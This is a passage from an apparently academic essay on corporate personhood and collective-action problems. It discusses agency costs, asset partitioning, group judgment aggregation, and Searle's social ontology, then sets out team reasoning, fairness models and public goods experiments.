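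In a workshop, this arrangement pays the enforcer out of what her enforcement saves. It works less well for a large company, whose surplus belongs to thousands of shareholders. Each of them has as little reason to watch the managers as Olson's wheat farmer has to pay his dues. For such companies, Alchian and Demsetz relied on competition from rival managers and on buyers who could gather enough votes to replace the current managers.

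### The firm as a legal fiction

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, studied what happens when managers spend other people's money. Suppose a builder owns her whole company and spends £10,000 of its funds on an office with a river view, which she values at £3,000. She is £7,000 worse off. If she has sold four fifths of the shares, the office costs her only £2,000 and she gains £1,000. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares or insist on an audit, and she may offer guarantees of good behaviour to reassure them. Jensen and Meckling use the term "agency costs" for the expense of watching her, the expense of her guarantees and whatever loss remains. Their theory explains why owners voluntarily accept audits and why lenders restrict what borrowers may do, without referring to any aim of the company itself.

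Michael Jensen and William Meckling conclude, much as Innocent IV did about cathedral chapters, that most organisations are legal fictions that serve as a "nexus" for contracts among individuals. They compare a firm's "behaviour" to that of the wheat market, which is the outcome of many people's bargains, and they think it seriously misleading to ask whether a firm has a social responsibility. They apply the same definition to universities, hospitals, cities and the US federal government.

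Reducing a corporation to its members is often useful as a habit of inquiry. When a newspaper reports that a company has decided to close a factory, it is sensible to ask which people decided and what they gained. The reduction is much less convincing when applied to cities. A householder who refuses to pay for a flood wall has signed nothing, and if "contract" includes implicit contracts, her agreement looks like the tacit consent attributed to Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship while asleep.

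Gindis (2009) raises another difficulty in *From Fictions and Aggregates to Real Entities* by pointing out that a nexus of contracts differs from a mere set of them. If each of the thirty members of the boat society made a separate contract with every other, they would need 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 contracts. If each contracted with the society instead, they would need thirty. The smaller number depends on there being a central party to contract with, which is hard to explain if that party is imaginary. Jensen and Meckling can answer that real people sign the contracts in the society's name. But Gindis replies that something can be a legal fiction, in the sense that the law constructs it, and still be real.

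Alchian took the contractual view far enough to write that "it is not silly" to regard a new stockholder's arrival as the creation of a new firm. A company with busily traded shares would then become a new firm many times a day, though it would still owe its suppliers the same money. Another economist, John Moore, objected that if firms are an illusion, it is hard to explain why people spend so much on merging them and breaking them up. He and Oliver Hart identified a firm with the assets it owns, which gives it a definite boundary. Gindis thinks this leaves the problem unsolved, because something else must hold the assets together, and the definition leaves out the people who work there.

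### One owner's unpaid debt

Ruth, Sam and Tom own a construction business in equal shares. Its yard and lorries are worth £300,000, and it owes a cement merchant £240,000. Ruth also owes a bank £120,000 for a restaurant that failed. For simplicity, suppose that none of them has any other property and that, without a company, each would be liable for a third of the business's debts.

In one example, Ruth and two equal partners run a business whose yard and lorries are worth £300,000. The business owes a merchant £240,000, and Ruth personally owes a bank £120,000. If the law does not recognise the business as a separate owner, a third of the property, worth £100,000, belongs to Ruth. The merchant claims £80,000 from her, a third of what the business owes him, and the bank claims its £120,000. Their claims rank equally, so each recovers half of what it claims. If the three have formed a company,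 the company owns the property and the merchant is paid in full first. That leaves £60,000, so Ruth's shares are worth £20,000. The bank can take over her shares, but it cannot force a sale of the lorries.

| Who receives the £300,000 | Without a company | With a company |
|---|---|---|
| Cement merchant (owed £240,000) | £200,000 | £240,000 |
| Ruth's bank (owed £120,000) | £60,000 | £20,000 |
| Sam and Tom together | £40,000 | £40,000 |

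Without the company, the merchant loses £40,000 because of a restaurant he may never have heard of, although the construction business could have paid him in full. To lend safely, he would have to check the private finances of all three owners and of anyone who later bought a share. *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) calls the rule that protects him "affirmative asset partitioning". It is the reverse of limited liability because it protects the firm's property from the owners' creditors.

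Hansmann and Kraakman then ask whether owners could produce the same result by contract. Ruth, Sam and Tom would have to promise the merchant that all their personal creditors, present and future, would agree to be paid from the business's assets only after him. Thirty owners with ten creditors each would need three hundred such agreements, and another whenever one of them borrowed again. Each owner would also be tempted not to seek these agreements, because lenders offer better terms when they keep their full claim, and the damage to the business's credit falls mostly on the co-owners. If Ruth never asked her bank to agree, the bank would have broken no promise, and the merchant could sue only Ruth, who has nothing. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that the law must impose the priority on people who have not agreed to it, so that at its core "organizational law is property law, not contract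 law". They consider limited liability less important because a firm could write it into its contracts with lenders.

Ricks (2016), in *Organizational Law As Commitment Device*, describes asset partitioning as the dominant view among scholars of business law. Asset partitioning defeats the claim that private bargains alone could produce the modern company. One of Hansmann and Kraakman's examples also counts against the cruder idea that a company is its members. A parent company wholly owns two subsidiaries, one that runs hotels and one that runs oil fields. The firm that supplies linen to the hotels can ignore the price of oil, because the oil company's creditors have no claim on the hotels. The two subsidiaries have the same sole member but different property and debts, so neither can be identical with that member.

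Individualists can concede some of this without giving up their view. A farmer's title to a field also binds strangers who never agreed to it, and nobody infers that the field has purposes. Hansmann and Kraakman themselves keep the phrase "nexus of contracts" and take it literally, treating the firm as the common party to everybody's contract. Jensen and Meckling acknowledged in a footnote that statutes and courts affect which contracts people make. Hessen concedes less, arguing in *Corporations* that American incorporation had become automatic by the mid-1840s, which left the state no independent role. But even a clerk who must register every valid application gives it an effect that the applicants could not. Ruth's bank has to wait behind the merchant because of a legal rule, whether or not an official had any choice about registering the company. The contractual theory survives if "contracts"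 becomes "contracts and property law", but its defenders must then admit that the state contributes something the members could not have created by agreement among themselves.

### Companies as chartered governments

Ciepley (2013), in *Beyond Public and Private*, argues that corporations have powers like those of governments, and that the state grants both their legal personality and their directors' authority to govern them. Corporations are therefore not simply private, but they are not simply public either, because they raise their own money, organise themselves and are run by private people.

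Ciepley bases his argument in *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property* on the claim that corporations, not human capitalists, own most of the means of production. A shareholder who drove off in one of the company's lorries would be stealing it. So the directors cannot have got their power over the lorries from the shareholders in the way that a landlord's agent gets his power from the landlord. The rule that Ruth's bank cannot take the yard is also less remarkable than it looks, since she never owned the yard.

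Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, agrees that law constitutes corporations but thinks shareholders can still own them. He considers Hansmann and Kraakman's conception, which includes ownership by investors, compatible with this role of law. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Ruth can own a third of the company while the company owns the lorry. She then owns a vote for the board, a share of any surplus, and the right to sell both.

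The comparison with government is strongest where leaving is hard, as it is for a miner who rents his house from the mine. It is weaker for a mason who can easily join another firm, and no company can imprison him for refusing to obey. Watson (2026), in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*, lists the "State-like attributes" that incorporation confers, including perpetual existence and locked-in capital, and argues that large technology platforms need structural regulation. The platforms' size and power probably support that conclusion better than their incorporation does, because a village bakery may have the same attributes.

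### Three directors and a leaking wall

Christian List and Philip Pettit raise a different objection in *Group Agency* (2011), about judgments instead of property. Suppose the flood wall has begun to leak. The construction company's three directors agree that the company should rebuild the wall at its own expense if and only if the concrete was faulty and the contract covers such faults.

| Director | Was the concrete faulty? | Does the contract cover it? | Should the company rebuild? |
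|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| George | Yes | No | No |
| Helen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. A company secretary who followed the majority on every question would have to tell the supplier that the concrete was faulty, the insurer that the contract covers the fault, and the town that the company need not rebuild.

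This can happen because different people make up the majorities on the two premises. Farah and George accept the first, and Farah and Helen accept the second, but only Farah accepts both. In general, if a share *s* of the voters accepts each of two premises, the share who accept both may be as low as 2*s* − 1. Here *s* is two thirds, and only one third accept both. To guarantee a majority for the conclusion, 2*s* − 1 must exceed one half, so more than three quarters must accept each premise. With ten premises, more than 95 per cent must accept each one.

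List and Pettit proved a more general result in 2002. When questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee complete and consistent group answers for every combination of consistent views the members might hold. The theorem is related to Arrow's, but concerns judgments rather than preferences.

The directors could avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises and accepting what follows, but the company would then rebuild the wall although two of its three directors think it should not. They could instead vote only on the conclusion and refuse to rebuild, but then they could not justify the refusal to the town, since a majority accepts each premise. Three friends choosing films can live with inconsistency because nobody depends on their reasons, but suppliers, insurers and courts depend on a company's reasons.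 Earlier decisions also constrain later ones. If the directors settled the question about the concrete in January and the one about the contract in March, then by June they have in effect decided to rebuild.

List and Pettit count something as an agent if it has a view of the world, has aims, and acts on them in a roughly rational way. They think a well-organised company meets this test, and that its judgment on a question may differ from its members' judgments. The company's judgments still depend on what its members think and do, so List and Pettit aren't claiming that a separate group mind exists. A sceptic may therefore object that they have described only a decision rule, not an agent. A spreadsheet containing the directors' answers to the first two questions would also produce the answer "rebuild", and nobody thinks a spreadsheet has beliefs.

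The spreadsheet is a fair reply to the voting example alone, but it leaves out what the directors do next. George, who thinks the contract does not cover the fault, has to draft the company's letter as though it did. If a laboratory later clears the concrete, the three directors must revise the company's position as a whole. Reading the company's earlier letters would therefore be a better way to predict the next one than polling the directors. Yet people do all the reasoning, and an individualist can compare George to a barrister who argues a client's case without believing it. The example shows that the company's view on each question is not simply the majority's view on that question, but everything about the company could still depend on what individuals think and do. Consistency also does not give the company a good of its own, as Duke's account of the common good would require, since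 a gang of thieves could be just as consistent.

### How acceptance makes a company real

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle distinguished brute facts, such as the height of a mountain, from facts that exist only because people collectively accept them. Many facts of the second kind have the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of printed paper counts as a ten-pound note in Britain, and a wooden piece counts as a king in chess. Such a status usually brings rights and duties. Filing certain documents counts as forming a company, which can then own a yard and owe money for cement.

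On this account, the company is constructed, because it would not exist if people stopped accepting the rules that create it. It is also real, because Ruth's bank cannot seize the yard, whatever Ruth or the bank believes about the nature of companies. A company's directors, bank and customers may even all think it solvent when it is not. They accept the rules, but whether the company can pay its debts depends on those rules together with the accounts.

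The philosopher Barry Smith objected to Searle's account that a banknote is a physical object with a special status, whereas no physical object has the status of being the company. Searle later allowed that people can create a company by declaration, without any such object, and that what they create consists of powers and duties held by actual people. An individualist could welcome this, but Searle also denied that "we intend" is a sum of many "I intend"s. In his example, the graduates of a business school each resolve to help humanity by getting rich, because each believes that selfishness benefits everybody. In a second version, they make a solemn pact to do so. Each graduate may behave the same way in both versions, but they are doing something together only in the second. Searle locates this shared intention in individual minds, so his account doesn't require a group mind, but it does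 require people who can think as members of a group.

In Searle's account, collective acceptance can explain why a company has powers, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to respect them. Slave-owners' legal title to the people they enslaved once rested on collective acceptance too. A natural-law theorist can therefore accept Searle's whole account of how companies exist and still ask which of their powers are just.

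### Routines, people and statutes

Searle's distinction, borrowed through the economist Richard Adelstein, reappears in a recent dispute among company lawyers. In *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics*, Micheler and Chim (2025) defend a modern version of Gierke's theory against two critics. Stephen Bainbridge, an American law professor who favours the nexus of contracts, thinks treating a company as a real entity mistakes an abstraction for a thing. He writes that "corporations do not do things, people do." Susan Watson objects that a company begins when somebody registers it under a statute, not when the law recognises an existing group. Her evidence includes the shelf company, which someone registers but never uses. She thinks the core of a company is a fund of rights, separate from human beings.

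Micheler and Chim reply by separating the organisation, a body of people with shared routines, from the company, the legal vehicle that usually serves it. They reject Gierke's comparison with a living organism because it makes the directors a brain and the staff mere limbs. They consider organisations real because their routines outlast the people who follow them and produce behaviour that would not otherwise occur. They cite Warren Boeker's study of fifty-three semiconductor firms, in which firms founded early in the industry's history were more likely to keep trying to be first to market, while later arrivals tended to look for a niche. They also cite Diane Vaughan's research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. She traced the disaster to a culture at NASA in which people had come to accept evidence of danger as normal, rather than to any one person's misconduct.

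The persistence of a routine is weaker evidence than they suggest that a corporation exists apart from its members. A new engineer may sign off damp concrete because her colleagues do and expect her to, and convention explains that much without a separate entity. Having real consequences is not enough to show that an entity exists either, since people may avoid a house because they fear a ghost that isn't there.

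To make his case, Bainbridge would have to explain the *Challenger* launch by the beliefs and incentives of particular managers, and give some reason to think that other managers in the same posts would have stopped it. Showing that human beings performed every act would not be enough, because Micheler and Chim already grant that. They need evidence that different people under the same routines would have gone ahead, and that the same people under better routines would not have. An experiment by Lynne Zucker supports part of this. She asked people to judge how far a point of light had moved, and their answers changed when they believed they were working within an organisation. This shows that a setting influences judgment, though an individualist can still say that it does so through what each person believes about the setting.

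Micheler and Chim agree with Watson that registration creates the company. They compare company law to a chair, whose shape suits a sitting person even though people also stand on chairs to change light bulbs. They thereby concede that a company need not have an organisation behind it, so their dispute with Watson is about what company law developed to do. To win it, they would have to show that the rules of company law match the needs of organisations better than the needs of investors who want to protect a fund. In *How Organizations Shape Corporate Law*, Micheler offers British examples, such as the directors' duty to promote the success of the company and the obstacles facing a shareholder who wants to sue on its behalf. These are reasonable evidence, although a rule that discourages lawsuits also protects a fund. Her point that every company must have at least one shareholder and one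 director is less persuasive, since one person can be both.

If a fund is what makes a company, Watson would have to explain why British law lets people form companies with little or no capital. She might answer that the law provides a container which its owners can fill later. But a shelf company with a capital of one pound is already a company, even though it has no organisation and hardly any fund.

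## Whether reasoning from the common good changes a collective-action problem

A company's directors ask what the company should do before each works out his own part. Householders who need a flood wall could ask the same question about their town. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player asks only what is best for himself, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Some natural-law theorists think this result depends on too narrow a view of practical reason, and that people who care about fairness would escape it. Rational-choice theorists reply that people who care about fairness have different payoffs.

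### Voting for the tax and bricking up the cellar

Finnis grants that self-interested players have a reason to introduce enforceable rules, since each does better when all cooperate than when nobody does. But he argues that, on game theory's assumptions, each also has a reason to secretly break the rules afterwards. Suppose the town taxes houses by cellar size to pay for the wall. Self-interested householders vote for the tax because they want the wall, then brick up half their cellars before the assessor calls.

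Hiring better assessors will stop some of the cheating in the town, but Finnis's criticism concerns what the players want. Each would most like to be exempt while everyone else obeys, so none of them can think universal obedience the best outcome just because it treats everyone equally and leaves nobody badly off. Egoists might still set up a government. An egoist who can't get an exemption may sincerely prefer strict assessors to no wall, though she will keep looking for an exemption.

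Several legal theorists had hoped the coordination game would explain law better, but Finnis thought it a poor model of law because nobody in that game gains by departing from the expected solution. Departing would be irrational rather than wrong, whereas laws against pollution or tax evasion are meant for people who could gain by breaking them.

Finnis also doubts that people come to such problems with a complete ranking of the options. A voter may find that one scheme for the river gives the cleanest water, another costs the least, and a third is the most likely to have honest officials. She has no overall ranking until she decides how much each of these matters, and she has no common unit for comparing them.

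His own solution requires players to care about reaching a fair outcome, and not only about getting the most of what they already wanted. They also need a procedure for choosing a scheme, because fair-minded people may favour different ones. Players like this can support a law without planning to evade it.

### Two generous neighbours

Finnis does not think altruism can replace fairness, and he cites a dilemma for altruists that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two neighbours wake to find snow on their drives. Each can clear his own drive in an hour but needs two hours for the other's, because he doesn't know where the flower beds are. Clearing the other's drive therefore takes two hours and saves its owner one. The table shows the hours each gains or loses, with the neighbour on the left first.

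| | Neighbour gives | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | −1, −1 | −2, 1 |
| **Do not give** | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

If each neighbour cares only about the other's time, he looks only at the other's number. In either column, the neighbour on the left prefers to give, since −1 is better than −2 and 1 is better than 0. The other reasons the same way. Both go out with their shovels and each loses an hour, so each leaves the person he cares about worse off than if neither had helped.

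The same thing happens to less extreme altruists, as long as each values an hour of his own time at less than half an hour of the other's. A neighbour who counted both people's hours equally would see that each favour wastes an hour, and would stay on his own drive. Finnis contrasts altruism, a term Auguste Comte invented in the nineteenth century, with friendship in the classical sense. A friend wants things to go well for both of them, and would not want the other to spend his morning this way.

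### Fairness written into the payoffs

Rational-choice theorists can accept all of this. If a householder cares about fairness, they can say, then whoever drew up her payoffs left something out. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), worked this reply out in a form that gives exact predictions. In their model, a player's utility depends on how much money he receives and on how it compares with what the others receive:

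utility = own money − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which he is ahead).

Both averages are over all the other players, counting as zero anyone who is not ahead in the one case or not behind in the other. The weight α measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and β how much he dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never greater than α and lies between 0 and 1. With only two people, someone whose β is one half doesn't mind whether he keeps a pound or gives it to the poorer person.

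In the four-player game described earlier, each player ends with 32 tokens if all contribute everything. A player who withdraws his 20 tokens ends with 44, while the others fall to 24. He gains 12 tokens, but being 20 ahead of everyone else lowers his utility by 20β. He therefore has no reason to withdraw if 20β is at least 12, which means β is at least 0.6. The same threshold applies to a partial withdrawal, because withdrawing g tokens gains him 0.6g and lowers his utility by βg. If everyone's β is at least 0.6, full contribution is stable without any penalties.

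Contributing nothing is stable too. The figures below are for a player with an α of 1 and a β of 0.7.

| | The other three contribute everything | The other three keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute everything** | 32 | −12 |
| **Keep everything** | 30 | 20 |

If he contributes alone, he has 8 tokens while the others have 28, and he minds being behind. He wants to contribute if the others do and hold back if they don't, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. Because the players care about fairness, they are no longer tempted to cheat, but they still need some confidence that the others will contribute.

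One selfish player is enough to destroy that confidence. Suppose he keeps his tokens while the other three contribute, leaving him with 44 and each of them with 24. If one contributor also withdraws, he gains 12 tokens and catches up with the free rider, which he likes, but moves 20 ahead of the remaining two, which he dislikes. Because β is never greater than α, these two effects together lower his utility by less than 7, which is less than the 12 he gains. He therefore withdraws, however fair-minded he is, and the other two then have even more reason to do the same.

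Based on the offers people make when bargaining over money, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that about 40 per cent of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have less. The chance that four strangers all reach the threshold is then 0.4⁴, or about one in forty, so the model predicts that most groups will fail. In the experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 per cent of players gave nothing in the last round.

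The same dislike of being behind becomes useful if players can punish one another. A contributor with an α of 1.5 will pay to reduce a free rider's winnings if removing each token costs the contributor less than a fifth of a token. This partly answers who would pay for an enforcer. One sufficiently resentful member may do it, even though an egoist would leave it to somebody else.

Wolff (2017) makes it harder to explain why cooperation fails without punishment. Based on the preferences people reveal, he finds that stable outcomes in which people contribute are possible far more often than Fehr and Schmidt's figures imply, but groups that play repeatedly do not settle on them. If he is right, many groups have enough fair-minded people to cooperate but still fail to, so something besides the players' preferences must matter.

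### What Sen thought a payoff leaves out

Fehr and Schmidt's model includes fairness in a game theorist's calculations, which Finnis claims is impossible, but its definition of fairness is narrow. A player who dislikes inequality is content if everyone keeps his tokens, because everyone then has the same amount. Fehr and Schmidt also predict that people will find it harder to cooperate when a public good is worth much more to some of them than to others. Finnis's farmer, who accepts the law against pollution because he thinks voting is a fair way to decide, may end up worse off than his neighbours and still think they have treated him fairly. A modeller could add another term for fair procedures, but there is no obvious limit to the terms he could add.

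Finnis would object even to a model that predicted the farmer's behaviour perfectly, because he thinks such theories treat friendship and fairness as things some people happen to want. In the model, a householder with a β of zero who bricks up her cellar makes no mistake, but Finnis thinks she has failed to recognise a real good. The dispute is over whether she has a reason to be fair, which no experiment could settle.

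In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) attacked the payoff approach on different grounds. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that his target came from Francis Edgeworth, a Victorian economist whose first principle of economics was that every agent acts only from self-interest. Sen distinguished two ways people depart from this principle, sympathy and commitment. Your concern is sympathy if hearing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, and commitment if you feel no worse but think the torture is wrong and are ready to help stop it.

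Sen thought that acting from sympathy is in an important sense egoistic, because the other person's relief is also your own. He first defined commitment as choosing something you believe will leave you worse off than another available choice. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, points out that this definition is incomplete, because Sen allowed that a committed choice may also happen to be the best one for the person who makes it. Sen's test is whether the person would still have made the choice if they had expected to gain less from it. Peacock concludes that a choice is committed because of the reason for it, whatever its effect on the person's welfare.

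Suppose two householders pay the flood tax in full, and both would feel uncomfortable if they cheated. A chemist offers them a pill that removes the discomfort. One was paying to avoid feeling bad, so she takes the pill, stops paying the tax and bricks up her cellar instead. The other has no use for the pill, because she was paying what she thought she owed. An economist who had only watched them pay might have given both the same β, but it describes the first woman much better than the second.

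A rational-choice theorist can answer that "utility" is only a number representing what a person chooses, not her comfort, so the second woman's sense of duty counts as one of her preferences. Sen objected that economists then use the same ranking to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" and concludes that a person with no use for these distinctions must be "a bit of a fool".

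This objection matters for the prisoner's dilemma. People find the dilemma troubling because both players end up worse off, which assumes that the payoffs measure welfare. If the payoffs record only what people choose, they can still be used to predict that both players will defect, but not to show that mutual defection leaves them worse off. Economists may define payoffs either way, but the individualist argument for the state works only if payoffs measure welfare as well as predict choice.

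In *Rational Fools*, Sen proposes that a person can also rank the preference rankings she might have. She may prefer not to help build the wall, yet think it would be better to be someone who wants to build if others do. He had applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma in a 1974 essay. If both players act as if they had the preferences of an assurance game, and each trusts the other to do so, both do better even by their actual preferences.

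Philip Pettit, who wrote about group agency with Christian List, finds it hard to see how anyone could act on a goal that is not his own, since anyone who adopts another's goal makes it his own. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) introduces this debate, in which Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen by appealing to collective goals. A violist who plays softly so that the cello can be heard is pursuing a goal that the quartet has together, rather than giving up her own goal for the cellist's.

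### High and Low

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a theory, usually called team reasoning, of how people reason about such goals. The philosopher Natalie Gold later worked on it with Sugden. Their favourite example is Hi-Lo, a game in which two players who cannot talk to each other each choose High or Low.

| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
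| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Standard game theory does not show that the players should choose High, though nearly everyone thinks this is obvious. High is the better choice only if the probability that the other player will choose it is above one third. He is in the same position, so his best choice depends on what he expects you to do. If both players expect Low, both will choose Low, and neither will have made an error by the theory's standards.

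Changing the payoffs does not help. If both players are perfectly benevolent and count each other's winnings as their own, the payoffs double to 4 and 2, but the problem remains. A dislike of inequality makes no difference either, because the two players always receive the same amount.

Chapman (2004), in *Private Rationality and Public Reasonableness*, explains that the players can solve the problem by first asking "What should we do?" Each player answers that both should choose High, then asks what his own part in that is. This lets him compare the two matching outcomes directly, although neither player could move from one to the other alone. Chapman, a legal scholar, finds similar reasoning in contract law. If a buyer and a seller disagree about whether they agreed on old oats or new, a court asks what their agreement most reasonably meant and works out from that what each owes.

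A defender of the standard theory can reply that players choose High because it stands out. Fehr and Schmidt argue this way about games in which players can punish free riders. Their model allows both full contribution and none, and they expect people to settle on full contribution because it is a natural focal point. That is probably correct as a prediction. But High stands out because it is best for the two players together, and a player who chooses it for that reason is reasoning much as Bacharach and Sugden describe.

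Team reasoning also recommends cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each player would gain by defecting. Chapman cites an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which players cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16 per cent when they knew he had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they did not know his choice. A fixed dislike of unequal outcomes cannot explain this result, because it would put the third rate between the first two. Shafir and Tversky suggest that people think collectively while the outcome still depends on both players, and individually once the other has chosen. The figures fit this explanation well, though some players may have half believed that by cooperating they could make the other do the same.

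A sensible team reasoner also has to allow for people who do not think as members of the team. In the example of the wall that is useless if it has a gap, two builders gain 1 each and a lone builder loses 3. Suppose each household thinks as part of the team with probability w and otherwise does nothing. If team members build, the two households' expected combined gain is 2w² − 6w(1 − w), which is positive only when w is above three quarters. Below that, the team's best plan is not to build. A public vote can help, because each household then knows which wall the town has chosen and has some reason to expect others to do their part.

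In *How We Cooperate* (2019), the economist John Roemer offers a related theory called Kantian optimisation. A Kantian optimiser asks what he would like everyone to do, himself included. In the four-player game, if everyone contributes g tokens, each ends with 20 + 0.6g, so he wants everyone to contribute all 20 and does so himself. He may be entirely selfish, because Roemer changes only how people choose, not what they want. Where people contribute different amounts, each asks whether he would like all the contributions to rise or fall in the same proportion. Roemer proved that in many games, if everyone contributes something and nobody wants such a change, no other outcome would be better for one person without being worse for another.

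People choose High under both theories, but the theories differ when people need to do different things. If a swimmer is in trouble, one neighbour should take the boat while the other telephones for an ambulance. In Roemer's simplest version, a person compares only outcomes in which both row or both telephone. Team reasoners can give each other different parts, so their theory better describes a town with councillors, masons and taxpayers.

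### A "we" and what is good for it

Team reasoning supports part of what natural-law theorists have claimed. Yves Simon conceded to Jacques Maritain that perfectly virtuous and informed people would all be drawn to the common good when only one course of action could secure it. Even this may be slightly too strong, because in the Hi-Lo game two benevolent players who know every payoff may still fail to coordinate unless they think about what they should do together. The common good, understood as a question that members ask about their shared situation, can therefore help them coordinate when adding up private preferences cannot.

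But the theory gives no rule for who belongs to the "we". Bacharach treated group identification as a psychological process that may or may not happen. If the householder who refuses to pay has never thought of herself as one of the townspeople, team reasoning gives her no reason to start. A natural-law theorist thinks she has a duty as a member of the town, however she thinks of herself. Team reasoning can also help two quarry owners fix the price of stone. They escape their own prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by undercutting the other, but the town pays more for its wall.

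Team reasoning also doesn't determine what is good for a group, even once people know who is in it. In Hi-Lo the payoffs settle that in advance, but in the case of Finnis's river, people who sincerely ask what we should do may still disagree about how much clean water is worth. John Rawls tried to answer such questions without relying on a view of the good, by asking what principles people would choose in their own interest if they did not know their place in society or their beliefs. Finnis objects that nobody in that position would choose a principle that favoured truth over error, because their own beliefs might turn out to be the erroneous ones, yet such a principle might still be fair. A follower of Rawls can reply that citizens disagree about which beliefs are erroneous, and that a government which picks the wrong ones can do great harm.

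Chapman's example shows that reasoning together can change the outcome. Two friends, here called Rose and Colin, want to have lunch but cannot contact each other. They would each get a payoff of 2 if they met at Bob's and 1 if they met at Andy's. If Rose went to Andy's and Colin to Bob's, she would get 3 and he would get nothing. If Rose went to Bob's and Colin to Andy's, both would get nothing. When they reason separately, Rose goes to Andy's because she does better there whatever Colin does. Colin, expecting this, goes there too, and they get 1 each. If they ask what they should do together, they meet at Bob's and get 2 each.

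Now suppose that Rose's solitary lunch is worth 5. If the best outcome for the two of them is the greatest total, Colin should go to Bob's and eat alone so that Rose can eat alone at Andy's, since 5 is more than 4. If the best outcome for two friends is to have lunch together, they should still meet at Bob's. Both are answers to the question "What should we do?", and Chapman accepts that either could guide them. The theory of team reasoning gives no basis for choosing between them. Aristotle would have chosen the second because of what he thought friendship was.

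## Whether people are as self-interested as the individualist model assumes

A purely self-interested player in a one-time public goods game with strangers keeps all their tokens. Since the 1970s, experimenters have run such games with schoolchildren, students and, more recently, samples of whole populations, and most players have contributed something to the group. Their reasons are harder to establish, because some players may not understand how their choices affect their earnings.

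### Tokens by telephone

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, reported twelve experiments run by telephone and post. In the first, thirty-two high-school students in Madison, Wisconsin, each had 225 tokens and believed that they belonged to a group of eighty. Each token a student kept earned one cent. Each token in the group fund earned an average of 2.2 cents, which all eighty members shared, so the contributor got back less than three hundredths of a cent. Marwell and Ames asked seven experts what theory predicted for such a game. One declined to answer, and five of the six who answered said that people would contribute nothing or almost nothing. The students contributed 42 per cent of their tokens.

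Later experiments changed one or two features at a time.

| Change from the first experiment | Average share contributed |
|---|---|
| Players had taken part before, and tokens were worth twice as much | 47% |
| Tokens were worth five times as much | 28–35% |
| The fund paid almost nothing until it held 44 per cent of all tokens | 51% |
| The group had to spend its earnings on something shared | 84% |
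| Players were graduate students of economics | 20% |

The economics students were in their first semester, and only two of the thirty-two could name the theory behind the experiment, so their courses had had little time to make them selfish. Marwell and Ames thought economics might attract people who already think about money this way, or that students might start to behave as their theories predict. Over a third of the economics students either refused to say what a fair contribution would be or gave answers too complicated to classify. More than three quarters of the other players said a fair person would give about half or more. Thirty-two students at one university are too few to show what economists in general are like, but their behaviour suggests that egoism describes some groups much better than others.

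The figure of 84 per cent comes from first-year students who were about to move into a university dormitory and whose floor had to spend the money together, on a party or a hi-fi for example. Students who would receive their earnings in cash gave 43 per cent. Marwell and Ames had expected the restriction on spending to discourage contributions. A natural-law theorist may see the higher figure as evidence of a desire for a good that people enjoy in common. But the restriction also gave an egoist a better reason to contribute, because everyone on the floor can listen to the whole hi-fi, while each gets only a small fraction of the cash.

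### Twenty-one answers

Marwell and Ames's players chose how much to contribute only once or twice. When people play many rounds and see the results, contributions usually fall. An egoist would say they learn that they earn more by giving less, but they may instead be giving less because others have.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich, none of them studying economics, play the four-player game described earlier just once. Each player held 20 tokens and made two decisions. The first was an ordinary contribution. For the second, they filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20. A four-sided die then determined which member of each group would contribute according to their table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. If those three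 had given 4, 6 and 8, the fourth gave the amount listed in their table for an average of 6.

Students could therefore lose money on any line of the table. They played only once and anonymously, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A purely self-interested student who understood the game would write 0 in all twenty-one boxes.

Thirteen of the forty-four did that. Twenty-two were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Six gave more as the others' average rose to about 10, then less as it rose further, and three fitted none of these patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly at every level, and most conditional cooperators gave a little less than the rest of the group. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled seventeen replications with more than 7,000 participants. On average, 62 per cent were conditional cooperators. Free riding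 was frequent, and hardly anyone gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did.

If the players understood the game, these results refute the claim that everyone acts only from self-interest. They also count against the opposite view that people are simply generous. Most players resemble the fair-minded player in Fehr and Schmidt's model, who wants to contribute if others do.

Conditional cooperation can also explain why contributions decline over repeated rounds. Suppose one player in a group of four always gives nothing, and each of the others gives the average of what the rest of the group gave in the previous round. If those three start by giving 10 tokens each, they each give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. By the tenth round they each give about a quarter of a token, so anyone who saw only that round would think all four players looked self-interested.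 Fischbacher and colleagues add that contributions would fall further because conditional cooperators tend to give slightly less than others do.

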